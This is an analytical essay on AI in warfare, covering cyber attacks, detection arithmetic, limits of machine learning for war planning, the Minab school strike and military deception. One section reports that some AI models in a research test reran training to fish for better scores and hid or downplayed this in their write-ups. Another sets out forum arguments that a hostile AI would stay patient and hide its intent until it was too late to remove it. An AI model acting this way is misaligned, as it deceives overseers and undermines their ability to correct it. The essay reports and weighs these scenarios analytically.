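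*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now. Attacks outside the laboratory had already begun to change. In September the evidence was still mixed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, but that attacks had not risen to match the surge in software repairs. By 24 November the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with cheap, widely available tools.

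This fits the forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals. A rise in easily detected attacks on badly defended organizations comes mostly from attackers who want quick results. It is little evidence of what a patient state can do, and patient intrusions are also the least likely to appear in such figures.

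Researchers disagree about which side AI will help more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (April 2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker, nine that it favours the defender, and 48 about its general character, and considered how AI would affect each. It concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer. The review came out well before the models described above, but its conclusion still seems right, because AI helps attackers find flaws and defenders repair them. Burdette and colleagues treat cyber offence versus defence as one of four competitions that AI could reshape, together with hiding versus finding, numbers versus quality, and central versus local command. They advise the US military to use AI for cyber resilience, the ability to keep working after an intruder has got in.

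### The arithmetic of staying hidden

Suppose an operation consists of n actions, and each escapes notice with probability q, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all of them escape notice is qⁿ. For 100 actions at 99 percent each, that is about 37 percent. Raising q to 99.9 percent brings it to about 90 percent, but with 1,000 actions it is about 37 percent again. An attacker who wants to take ten times as many actions at the same overall risk must therefore cut the chance of detection per action to about a tenth. AI reduces the effort each small action takes, which may tempt planners to take too many.

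Spare cells protect a plan against failure. If an attack needs three working cells and has exactly three, each with a 70 percent chance of working, it has a 34 percent chance of success. With five cells, the chance that at least three work is 84 percent. But more cells also mean more trucks, messages and people that someone could notice. The table assumes that each cell requires 20 actions, that each action has a 99 percent chance of escaping notice, and that a single discovery ruins the whole plan.

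| Cells | At least three work | Nobody notices anything | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 34% | 55% | 19% |
| 4 | 65% | 45% | 29% |
| 5 | 84% | 37% | 31% |
| 6 | 93% | 30% | 28% |

The fifth cell barely helps, and the sixth makes the plan worse. If each action had a 99.9 percent chance of escaping notice, the sixth cell would instead raise the overall chance from 76 to 82 percent. Better concealment therefore allows larger operations as well as safer ones.

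Whether one discovery ruins the whole plan depends on how the defender responds. If police find one truck full of drones and treat it as an isolated crime, the attacker loses only that truck. With 100 actions that each have a 99 percent chance of staying hidden, there is a 92 percent chance that the defender notices no more than two, and a plan with a few spares could survive that. If the first discovery instead leads to a nationwide search for similar trucks, all 100 actions must stay hidden, and the attacker's chance drops to 37 percent. In this example, linking cases helps the defender more than doubling the detection rate, which alone would lower the attacker's chance only to 68 percent.

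Connecting reports also helps when each one is too weak to act on. Suppose a government puts the odds of a hidden attack at 1 in 10,000, then finds a trace that is twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if none is. The odds are still only 1 in 5,000, too low to justify closing a border. Fourteen independent traces of that strength would multiply the original odds by about 16,000 and make an attack more likely than not.

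The hard part is knowing which fourteen traces belong together. A program that searches millions of freight and phone records for suspicious combinations will find many coincidences. If it selects traces because they fit a theory, they are no longer independent evidence for that theory. A government that acts on every match will also stop many harmless trucks, as Russia did after Spider's Web.

An attacker's own actions are not independent in practice either. If every truck carries the same kind of forged papers, an official who recognizes one set can find them all. Shared papers also make complete secrecy more likely than the formula implies, because they usually fool either everyone or no one. In the extreme case, where either all 100 actions are detected or none are, the chance that nobody notices anything is 99 percent rather than 37 percent. An attacker who uses one method will be caught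 less often than one who uses a hundred, but when caught will lose the whole operation.

### Would a hostile AI move slowly?

So far the attacker has been a state, but some writers on internet forums about AI risk expect an AI that turned against people to behave the same way. In their view, the AI would gain influence without an obvious war between humans and machines. It would stay useful and have a harmless explanation for each step. People who suspected something would hesitate to say so, because a false alarm would be embarrassing and damaging. Others would depend on the AI, or profit from it, and would defend it. By the time nearly everyone agreed the AI was dangerous, it would be too late to remove it.

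A related argument about war between two AIs is that each should wait until it has an attack that is almost certain to work and hard to trace, because an AI that attacks and fails has revealed itself and may be destroyed. It would attack sooner only if waiting let its rival pull ahead.

The argument is most convincing about access. Spider's Web required smugglers, but people give AI systems access deliberately, as the Pentagon is doing with the AI agents in its Agent Network. An AI in that position would already have done the first part of the work, and perhaps the second. But its owners would know what access it had and could record how it used it.

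The argument is also weak as a prediction, because a patient hostile AI and a harmless one would look the same for years. Good behaviour would therefore not be evidence for or against the theory. Telling the two apart would require more than observing the AI's ordinary conduct, such as tests in which it believes nobody is watching.

Some forum members doubt that a very capable AI would bother with secrecy, because concealment takes time and rules out the most direct moves. This is a fair point about an AI that could win quickly in the open, but one only somewhat better than people at planning would have good reason to fear discovery. Others reply that people would have AIs of their own, not all of which would join the hostile one. If these AIs were different enough from each other, the hostile AI would have to hide from systems about as capable as itself.

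Three practical difficulties apply both to a hostile AI and to a state that uses AI.

An attacker cannot rehearse the real attack. Ukraine could test a drone and a truck, but it could not find out in advance how the guards at five bases would respond on the same day. Weaver thinks the operation needed "no small amount of luck". An AI could run the plan through a simulator thousands of times, but the simulated guards would only be as realistic as the information about the real ones. Defenders can practise too. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise set during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Members of two US House committees played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing.

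People and goods still have to move. Software can plan a truck's route in a second, but the drive still takes days and passes cameras, weighbridges and police. An operation confined to computers avoids this, but it has to do enough damage through computers alone. Sulmeyer's account of past cyber operations suggests that this is difficult and that the results are hard to predict. A hostile AI without a body would also depend on human help, although the Russian drivers show that people can help without knowing it.

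The defender can use AI too, to connect the traces. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected intruders in its network almost at once with the help of AI agents. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* uses the case to argue that AI will give attackers opportunities in the short term but favour defenders in the long term. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, is less hopeful and says that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

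Both may be right about different defenders. A company can let an agent read every record on its own network, so an intruder has to avoid looking unusual in any of them. A country's warning signs are scattered among customs offices, phone companies, landlords and several intelligence services, many of which are unwilling or legally unable to share what they know. An attacker who spreads an operation across them benefits more from this lack of sharing than from making each step clever. AI could read all the records if someone were allowed to combine them, but that would require surveillance that many democracies would refuse in peacetime, when the preparations take place.

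## What machine learning needs and what war supplies

An attacker who cannot rehearse a strike has to rely on experience or a simulator. In February 2024 Marcus argued that machines have too little of either for war. Wars change with technology, politics, geography, climate and "thousands of other variables", so nobody can simulate them perfectly. Specialized AI had mastered games with stable rules that are easy to simulate, such as chess and Go, but had never done well in unpredictable environments. General-purpose models such as GPT-4 could not even handle the stable games, and Marcus wrote that letting them run a war "would be malpractice".

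He also listed Diplomacy among the stable games. This was an awkward choice because, although its rules hardly change, its players bargain and switch sides, and AI had learned to play it well anyway.

The argument combines several difficulties. War offers few examples to learn from, and each war differs from the last. Simulators of war are wrong in places. Results come late and people dispute them, and nobody has found a good way to turn a war's aims into a score. Marcus stresses the differences between wars and the errors in simulators, while other sceptics raise the rest.

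### Few examples, and wars unlike the last one

Zhang and colleagues faced the shortage of examples in a RAND study that had software plan attacks on air defences. Air forces have flown few real missions of this kind by the standards of modern machine learning, and nearly all of them succeeded. The lack of failures is as serious as the small number of missions, because a system trained only on successes cannot learn what causes a failure. After 100 missions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, and the records would not show which missions had been dangerous.

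Christopher Lawrence's collection of 752 battles is large by military standards. But ten yes-or-no questions about a battle, such as whether the attacker achieved surprise, have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so many combinations would have no example in the collection. It can support a rough rule about force ratios, but not a reliable answer about a particular combination of circumstances.

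Developers usually respond to such shortages by training a system in a simulator and transferring what it has learned to the real world. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, explains that reinforcement learning often needs too many trials to use directly in the real world. A faithful simulator should greatly reduce the number of real trials, but the method still needs some, and a country at peace may have none.

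Even a long record of past wars can mislead a system if the conditions it is used in differ from those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. In June 1967 Israeli tanks and aircraft defeated three Arab armies in six days. In October 1973 Israeli commanders again sent tanks forward with little infantry, but Egyptian foot soldiers now had large numbers of guided anti-tank missiles, and new air defences kept Israeli aircraft away from the Suez Canal. A system trained on the 1967 war would probably have recommended much the same attack. The Israelis changed their methods and crossed the canal ten days into the war.

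So distribution shift affects human staffs too, and the Israelis recovered because they learned quickly. A fair test of a machine would measure both whether it makes the first mistake and how fast it recovers from a surprise.

Some shifts are also much milder than others. Zhang and colleagues expected their software to handle changes in the number and position of aircraft and missiles fairly easily. Those changes involve only familiar equipment, whereas the Egyptian missiles changed what a tank could safely do.

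A system can also fit its few examples too closely, which engineers call overfitting. Gallitelli illustrates this with a product that costs $1.00 for 100 grams, $1.50 for 150 and $2.00 for 200. An overfitted model draws a complicated curve through all three points instead of finding the simple rule of one cent per gram, and then gets the price of 120 grams wrong. Gallitelli fears that tactical plans could likewise be perfect for the simulated world and fail outside it.

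### Late results and aims that are hard to score

American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003, and that May the campaign looked like a success. By 2006 Iraq was in a sectarian civil war. People still argue about whether the main mistake was sending too few troops, disbanding the Iraqi army or invading at all. An AI system learning from that war would have received its most important feedback years late, and the feedback would not have shown which decision to change.

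Commanders also never see the results of the plans they rejected. A chess program can go back and try the other move, but nobody can run the occupation of Iraq again with twice as many soldiers.

The choice of score causes separate problems. Gallitelli objects that COA-GPT's points for losses and bridge crossings leave out harm to civilians, the will of the enemy and the population, and anything that happens after the battle. The scoring also gives every loss the same value. A plan that bypasses the enemy can score lower than one that destroys him, even when it is the better plan.

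Gallitelli writes that the Pentagon repeated its Vietnam mistake in Iraq and Afghanistan by counting dead insurgents, completed operations and secured objectives. The counterinsurgency writer David Kilcullen criticized such figures because they left out popular support, the quality of government and whether the effort could last. Bad measures may do more damage when a machine uses them, because it optimizes its score more consistently than any staff does. Zhang and colleagues warn that the choice of reward can drastically change how software behaves, often in ways its designers did not expect.

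James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen, writing for CSIS, also notes that no score can capture some questions, such as when a state should sue for peace. Generals cannot score those questions either, and they have always planned campaigns for governments that had only half decided what they wanted.

### What a small error in a simulator can cost

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo it had tested mostly with dummy warheads. In combat the torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy took nearly two years to find and correct all the faults. Wayne Hughes, a historian of naval tactics whom Gallitelli cites, found that weapons consistently do worse in war than people expected. A simulator that relied on the navy's 1941 test results would have greatly overestimated how many Japanese ships the torpedo would sink.

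The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds how far such errors can mislead a planner. It treats a campaign as a series of steps, each of which earns a reward between 0 and 1. The planner discounts the future, counting a reward g times as much for each step it is delayed, where g is a little below 1. The planner therefore looks about 1/(1−g) steps ahead, which is 10 steps if g is 0.9 and 100 if g is 0.99. The most any plan can earn, after discounting, is also 1/(1−g). The simulator's error, e, is the largest share of probability it assigns to the wrong outcomes in any one step.

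Suppose the simulator gets the rewards right. In each step, up to e of the probability goes astray. At worst, going astray costs the plan everything it could still have earned, which is g/(1−g). The same loss can recur at every later step, and adding up about 1/(1−g) steps of it gives the largest possible error in the plan's value:

g·e/(1−g)²

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this overstates the danger, because it can count the same probability as wrong more than once. After t steps, at least (1−e)ᵗ of the probability still matches the simulator. The exact worst case is therefore g·e/(1−g+g·e) of the most a plan can earn.

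A planner who picks the plan that scores best in the simulator can fall short of the best plan's result by up to twice the simulator's largest error on any single plan, because the simulator may score the chosen plan too high and the best plan too low.

| Error per step (e) | Steps ahead | Error in one plan's value, older formula | Error in one plan's value, exact worst case | Limit on the loss from picking the plan that looks best |
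| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 9.9% | 9.0% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 50% | 99.5% |

With an error of 0.01 over 100 steps, the older formula guarantees almost nothing. The exact figure is half as large, but it still gives almost no guarantee to someone searching for the best plan.

Lobel and Parr use an example to prove that their worst case can occur, and the example translates easily into military terms. Suppose a supply road always stays open in a simulator, but in reality the enemy has a 1 percent chance each day of cutting it for good. With g at 0.99, the road is worth 100 days of supply in the simulator but only about 50 in reality. The error is also hard to detect, because the road has a 55 percent chance of staying open through 60 days of observation.

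If the rewards are also wrong, by up to 0.1 per step, a plan's value can be off by up to another 10 percent of the maximum, however far ahead the planner looks.

These are worst cases, and in practice some errors cancel out. But they are less likely to cancel when a search chooses the plan, because it favours plans that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. The lemma also assumes that the simulator includes every situation and action that matters, and that e is small in all of them. The navy could not have known its own e without firing live torpedoes.

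The strongest AI models can now find some of these errors themselves. In the newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes an experiment in which researchers broke a simulator in several ways. A couple of the best models measured where it was still accurate and adjusted their estimates accordingly. Older and open-weight models did not manage this. The result weakens the argument about wrong simulators wherever they can be checked against real data. Armed forces have plenty of data on fuel consumption and flying times, but hardly any on what makes a government surrender.

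### Moves that a planner cannot take back

Frequent replanning limits the damage from a wrong simulator. When a staff replans from the actual position of its forces, it removes the accumulated error in their predicted position. With e at 0.01, at least 90 percent of the probability still matches the simulator after 10 steps, but the guarantee falls to 37 percent after 100. On the supply road, a staff that replans every day learns of the cut within a day and sends the trucks another way. But the simulator will still show the next road as perfectly safe unless somebody corrects it.

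AI makes replanning fast. The tools in the Air Force's trials produced new options in seconds, so a headquarters could replan whenever a report arrived. COA-GPT's heavy losses probably resulted from a lack of replanning.

Some military moves cannot be replanned once they begin. In June 1944 Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings by a day because of a weather forecast. Early on 5 June he gave the final order, and by that night thousands of ships were on their way and the first paratroopers were in the air. If he had waited two weeks for the next suitable tides, the fleet would have met one of the worst June storms in the Channel for decades. He had to act on a single forecast, and he could not have brought the paratroopers back if a later report had contradicted it.

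A surprise attack also works only once. A cyber weapon may too, because the victim can repair the flaw it used. Decisions about which ships to build take years to reverse.

The strongest claims for AI concern moves like these. To win a war before the enemy notices it, a side must get the opening strike right the first time. Preparations for the strike leave more room for correction, since a planner can replace a lost truck. A long air campaign leaves even more, because the staff sees some results every morning.

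### From GPT-4 to the models of late 2026

Marcus argued that general-purpose AI was too weak for war, citing GPT-4, which played chess about as well as the best programs of 1976 and rock-paper-scissors at the level of a small child. Both examples concerned one generation of models. His broader point was that AI fails in unpredictable surroundings, and a better test of that is how well models cope with situations they have never seen.

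*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the ARC Prize Foundation's test of this, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to discover by trial and error what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but the leading AI models scored under 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026.

GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, according to ARC Prize's results table. The test's software was partly responsible for the low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model had passed the first level of one game on the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

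In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. In November GPT-6.2 Astra raised the standard score to 70.3 percent, but Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached 100 percent only with the adapted setup. A headquarters would use whichever setup worked best, so the adapted scores are more relevant to military use.

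ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the median person who completed them, and about half as many on average. In a separate trial, GPT-6 Astra could also write and run programs. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it in effect built its own simulator of an unfamiliar fight. It first wrote a program to find its way through, then added rules for combat and for the patrols, and used another program to keep checking its predictions against what happened.

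Such systems do not need a data centre. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports a score of about 76 percent with an open model on a single graphics card, without internet access. The agent tried a few actions at a time and recorded which rules it had confirmed and which it had ruled out. A field headquarters that had lost its communications could run something similar.

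These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can handle only what it has seen in training. The games are unfamiliar, but they don't change once the agent has understood them. ARC Prize notes that the games' mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, unlike the real world. A test closer to Marcus's point would change the rules halfway through without warning, as the Egyptian missiles did in 1973, and count how many moves the agent needed to notice.

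AI has also become better at learning from practice. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and reported that AI struggled to learn from the experience. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three newer models improved substantially over ten games, nearly as much as people do. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November. A war can't be replayed like a board game, but an air force that flies similar raids every day gets something close to this kind of practice.

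### Forecasting and its limits

Forecasting is closer to strategy than puzzle games are, because the questions concern what governments, companies and other people will do. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August, de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, thought they were close.

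In a separate Metaculus comparison, ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) also reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so the choice of bots mattered a lot.

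A staff with the best forecasting systems of 2026 could probably get well-calibrated estimates for many questions like how fast the French would react in the Ardennes in 1940. But commanders need to know what will happen if they attack and what will happen if they wait, and they will see the outcome of only the option they choose. The enemy also has a reason to prove the forecast wrong, which is rarely true of the people whose behaviour is forecast on Metaculus.

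### Where the models fall short

Models do much worse when nobody can tell them quickly whether they are on the right track. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for improving an AI model after its initial training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. The researchers compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading that ignored how slow the attempt was. Fable 5's best attempt did not improve performance.

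Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, although their reasoning in the transcripts identified this as misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its reruns out. American units in Vietnam inflated their body counts for similar reasons, so a commander can't assume that replacing people with AI will make progress reports more honest.

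An important limit of the test is that no model that has mastered ARC-AGI-3 has yet taken it without having seen the answer. Both models are from before September, and the newer ones that Epoch AI tried had probably seen the human method during training. The newer models still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that both finding an idea and carrying it out were difficult.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, describes a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished studies. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

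Ordinary office work is a less extreme case. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is very fast progress, but the model's work was still worse than a professional's on most projects.

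Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best averaged 65 percent. In November, neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong and colleagues point out that high benchmark scores can overstate what a model can do at work, because most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for them. Planning a campaign resembles this office work in one way, since the planner has to find out what matters before starting.

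### Which of these tasks resembles a war?

| Task | When the result comes | Length | Opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-3 | After every action | About ten minutes per game for a person | None that adapts |
| Forecasting | Often weeks or months later, but usually clear | One estimate, with updates | None |
| Inventing a training method | After each experiment, with a lot of random variation | 3,000 hours of chip time | None |
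| Freelance projects | At the end, when a person judges the work | One project | None |
| Stratego or Generals.io | At the end of each game, with no dispute | One game | Skilled, but bound by the rules |
| A military campaign | Partly at once, partly years later, and open to dispute | Weeks to years | Skilled, and free to change the rules |

AI has done best at tasks with quick, clear feedback, even in games against champions whose pieces it cannot see. It has done worst at inventing a training method, the task whose feedback is probably most like war's. In a military campaign, the feedback is at least as poor and an opponent is also trying to win. None of these tests has combined feedback that poor with such an opponent.

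This makes late and ambiguous feedback the strongest part of the argument. Marcus now emphasizes it more. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive and was pleased that it builds explicit models of its surroundings, which he had long argued AI would need. He said the key question was how robust that ability is. He expected the model to do best where someone can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. This claim is more careful than the 2024 one, and the Epoch AI tests support it.

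The shortage of wartime examples limits learning less than it did, because language models bring general knowledge to new problems and the best ones can now work out unfamiliar rules in fewer attempts than most people. The shortage still makes plans hard to test. A model trained without examples of real attacks on modern air defences may give an air force a good plan, but the air force will have no record of such attacks to check it against.

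Marcus was right that nobody can simulate a war perfectly, but generals have always planned without a perfect simulation, as Eisenhower's staff did for the Channel crossing. To be useful, a machine only has to be wrong less often than the people it advises, or about less important things. Whether it is depends on the kind of decision, because mathematically, a simulator's errors do more damage to long plans that nobody can revise than to short ones that a staff corrects every day.

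Scoring outcomes against a war's aims is nearly as hard as it was in 2024, and a more capable model will not remove that difficulty while leaders disagree about what they want. This is a weak argument for preferring human planners, because they work for the same leaders and face the same problem.

Any judgement about what models cannot do may also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. For now, AI seems likely to overtake human staffs first at tasks that repeat every day and show results by the next morning, such as routing convoys and assigning aircraft to raids. It will probably take much longer to overtake them at planning the opening strike, which nobody can practise on the real enemy.

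## Missing information, deception and opponents who adapt

Even with a perfect simulator, a staff has to enter the enemy's location. Its information may be missing, out of date or falsified by the enemy, or it may be correct only until the enemy sees what the staff is doing and responds differently. The invented campaign for the port illustrates each of these problems. Blue's best plan was to lure two of Red's four battalions to the empty hill and attack the two left in the port, for an expected score of 13.

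| What goes wrong | What Blue meets in the port | Blue's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue's last report is old, and Red now has seven battalions | Five battalions | 0 |
| Red sends inflatable vehicles to the hill and keeps its battalions in the port | Four battalions | 11 |
| Red fell for the trick last time, so it ignores the hill and brings in a fifth battalion | Five battalions | 0 |

The planning software makes no mistake in any of these cases. It calculates an expected score of 13 each time, and more computing power would not change that. Blue needs a newer report in the first case and another kind of sensor in the second. In the last case, Blue needs a plan that still works if Red has learned from experience.

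### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults.

The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door. Just Security reports that it was separated from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, and the school got a fence, three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's record still labelled it as part of the base. According to The New York Times (2026), officers at Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

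US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that an analyst had raised concerns about the site as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating it as a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two main failures: the analyst's note went unnoticed, and the systems involved did not exchange information.

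CNN's sources describe a different failure, in which senior commanders bypassed warnings in their databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Connecting the databases would have helped with the analyst's note, but not with commanders who saw a warning and went ahead.

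O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and an official told CNN that it had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed more study.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike conflict:

- In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.
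- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relies on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two.
- Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls AI's role unclear. But Klare also attributes to a preliminary military assessment the finding that the school was on "an AI-generated target list".
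- O'Connor, writing in November, cites media reports that blame over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

Some of these accounts may describe different steps. People could have put the base on a list years ago, and software could have moved it up the queue in February. No public information shows whether Maven or Claude proposed, ranked or checked this particular target.

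Such an error could pass through Maven. Maven ranks weapons by factors such as distance, so a wrong label doesn't affect the ranking. Air Force Times reports that Claude also drafted legal justifications for strikes, and a justification drafted from the same record would repeat the error. A reviewer would then see several documents that agree and might not realize they all depend on a single database entry.

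Speed increases the damage from a given error rate. Suppose one record in 500 labels a civilian building as military. A force that strikes 13,000 targets would then hit 26 such buildings, and working faster would leave less time to catch the errors. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports.

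AI might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that an internet search would have found the school, and that satellite images showed the new walls and entrance. The military has software that compares old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison. Suppose a program caught 90 percent of the wrong labels and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the correct ones. It would flag about 280 of the 13,000 targets, including 23 of the 26 civilian buildings. At half an hour each, 18 analysts could review them all in a working day, which is very little work for a list that took decades to compile.

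Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so do not get them. Even with the program, commanders in a hurry might have ignored its warnings as they ignored the others.

### Software that plans deception

Nobody in Iran was trying to mislead the Americans about the school. In October 2019 Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal of RAND considered deliberate deception in *Military Deception*, an essay that first appeared in War on the Rocks. They argued that AI might thicken the fog of war, and they coined the term "fog of war machines" for automated planners that decide what false picture to show an enemy and how.

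Geist also co-wrote the RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, which takes the idea further. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, such a planner would direct swarms of decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. It would also reveal some real forces at moments chosen to confuse. Much of this is scheduling, which computers already do well. Satellite orbits are predictable, so finding the gaps between passes doesn't need advanced AI.

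A decoy only has to look real to the sensor observing it. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden replicas of its American rocket launchers. They would have looked fake up close, but Russian drone operators saw them through a camera from high above. Ukrainian officials said that summer that the replicas had drawn at least ten cruise missiles. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* describes an electronic equivalent, a transmitter that sends the same signals as a real target. A small box on a truck can therefore imitate a headquarters if the enemy is relying only on signals to identify it.

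Geist and Blumenthal also describe a way to spoil the enemy's training data. A program that detects faked radio traffic has to learn from examples of real traffic. An army can add flaws typical of faked messages to its genuine ones, so the enemy collects few clean examples. The enemy's detector may then reject real orders as fakes. If its developers make it less strict, it will accept fakes.

*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how China's armed forces train for "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed poisoned data to an opponent, and to notice when their own AI is wrong. Defense One (2025) lists products that Chinese companies sell for this purpose, including a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts. The training and sales brochures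 show that China takes the idea seriously, but not that it works against a modern American system.

Deception can also kill civilians. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) considers a force that makes its enemy see troops where there are civilians. The enemy then bombs the civilians, and it is unclear how much legal responsibility falls on the side that created the false picture. The result could look much like Minab, except that the target would have been mislabeled on purpose.

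An automated planner would have serious difficulty finding out whether the enemy believed its deception. Before the Normandy landings, the British could check because they were reading German secret messages and controlled Germany's spies in Britain. Without sources like these, the planner would have no feedback to learn from. It could still create confusion by producing many decoys, but persuading an enemy of one particular false story, as the Allies did in 1944, is much harder.

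### Is it easier to hide or to find?

Many writers expect the opposite of what Geist and Blumenthal predict. SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025), a strategy paper from a Washington think tank, describes a battlefield where new sensors make forces more visible. Geist and Blumenthal quote a line from a *Foreign Affairs* essay about some future sensors leaving "nowhere to hide". They think the belief that information technology always favours the finder is more wishful thinking than technical assessment.

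RAND's 2026 report gives a mathematical reason for doubt. A side that combines several sensors has to work out which detections belong to the same vehicle. If three sensors each see the same ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match their reports. With ten decoys added, there are about 6 × 10³⁶. This kind of problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

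This argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness describes the difficulty of finding exact answers in the worst cases. Air traffic systems match radar reports well enough every day with approximate methods. A clever opponent will try to create the worst cases, but must solve a hard planning problem to do so. RAND makes the simpler and more convincing point that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have. If a decoy and a launcher look identical to every available sensor, no amount of computing will tell them apart.

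In most cases, decoys will look slightly different from real launchers, and the number of decoys then matters. Suppose an army has 20 launchers and 180 decoys. The enemy's software recognizes 95 percent of the launchers but also mistakes half of the decoys for launchers. It will flag 19 launchers and 90 decoys, so only 17 percent of the missiles fired at flagged targets will be aimed at real launchers. If better software mistakes only a tenth of the decoys for launchers, the share rises to 51 percent. The army can lower it to 17 percent again by putting out 900 decoys. Whether hiding works therefore depends heavily on whether the 720 extra decoys, with the people and trucks to move them, cost less than the missiles they would waste.

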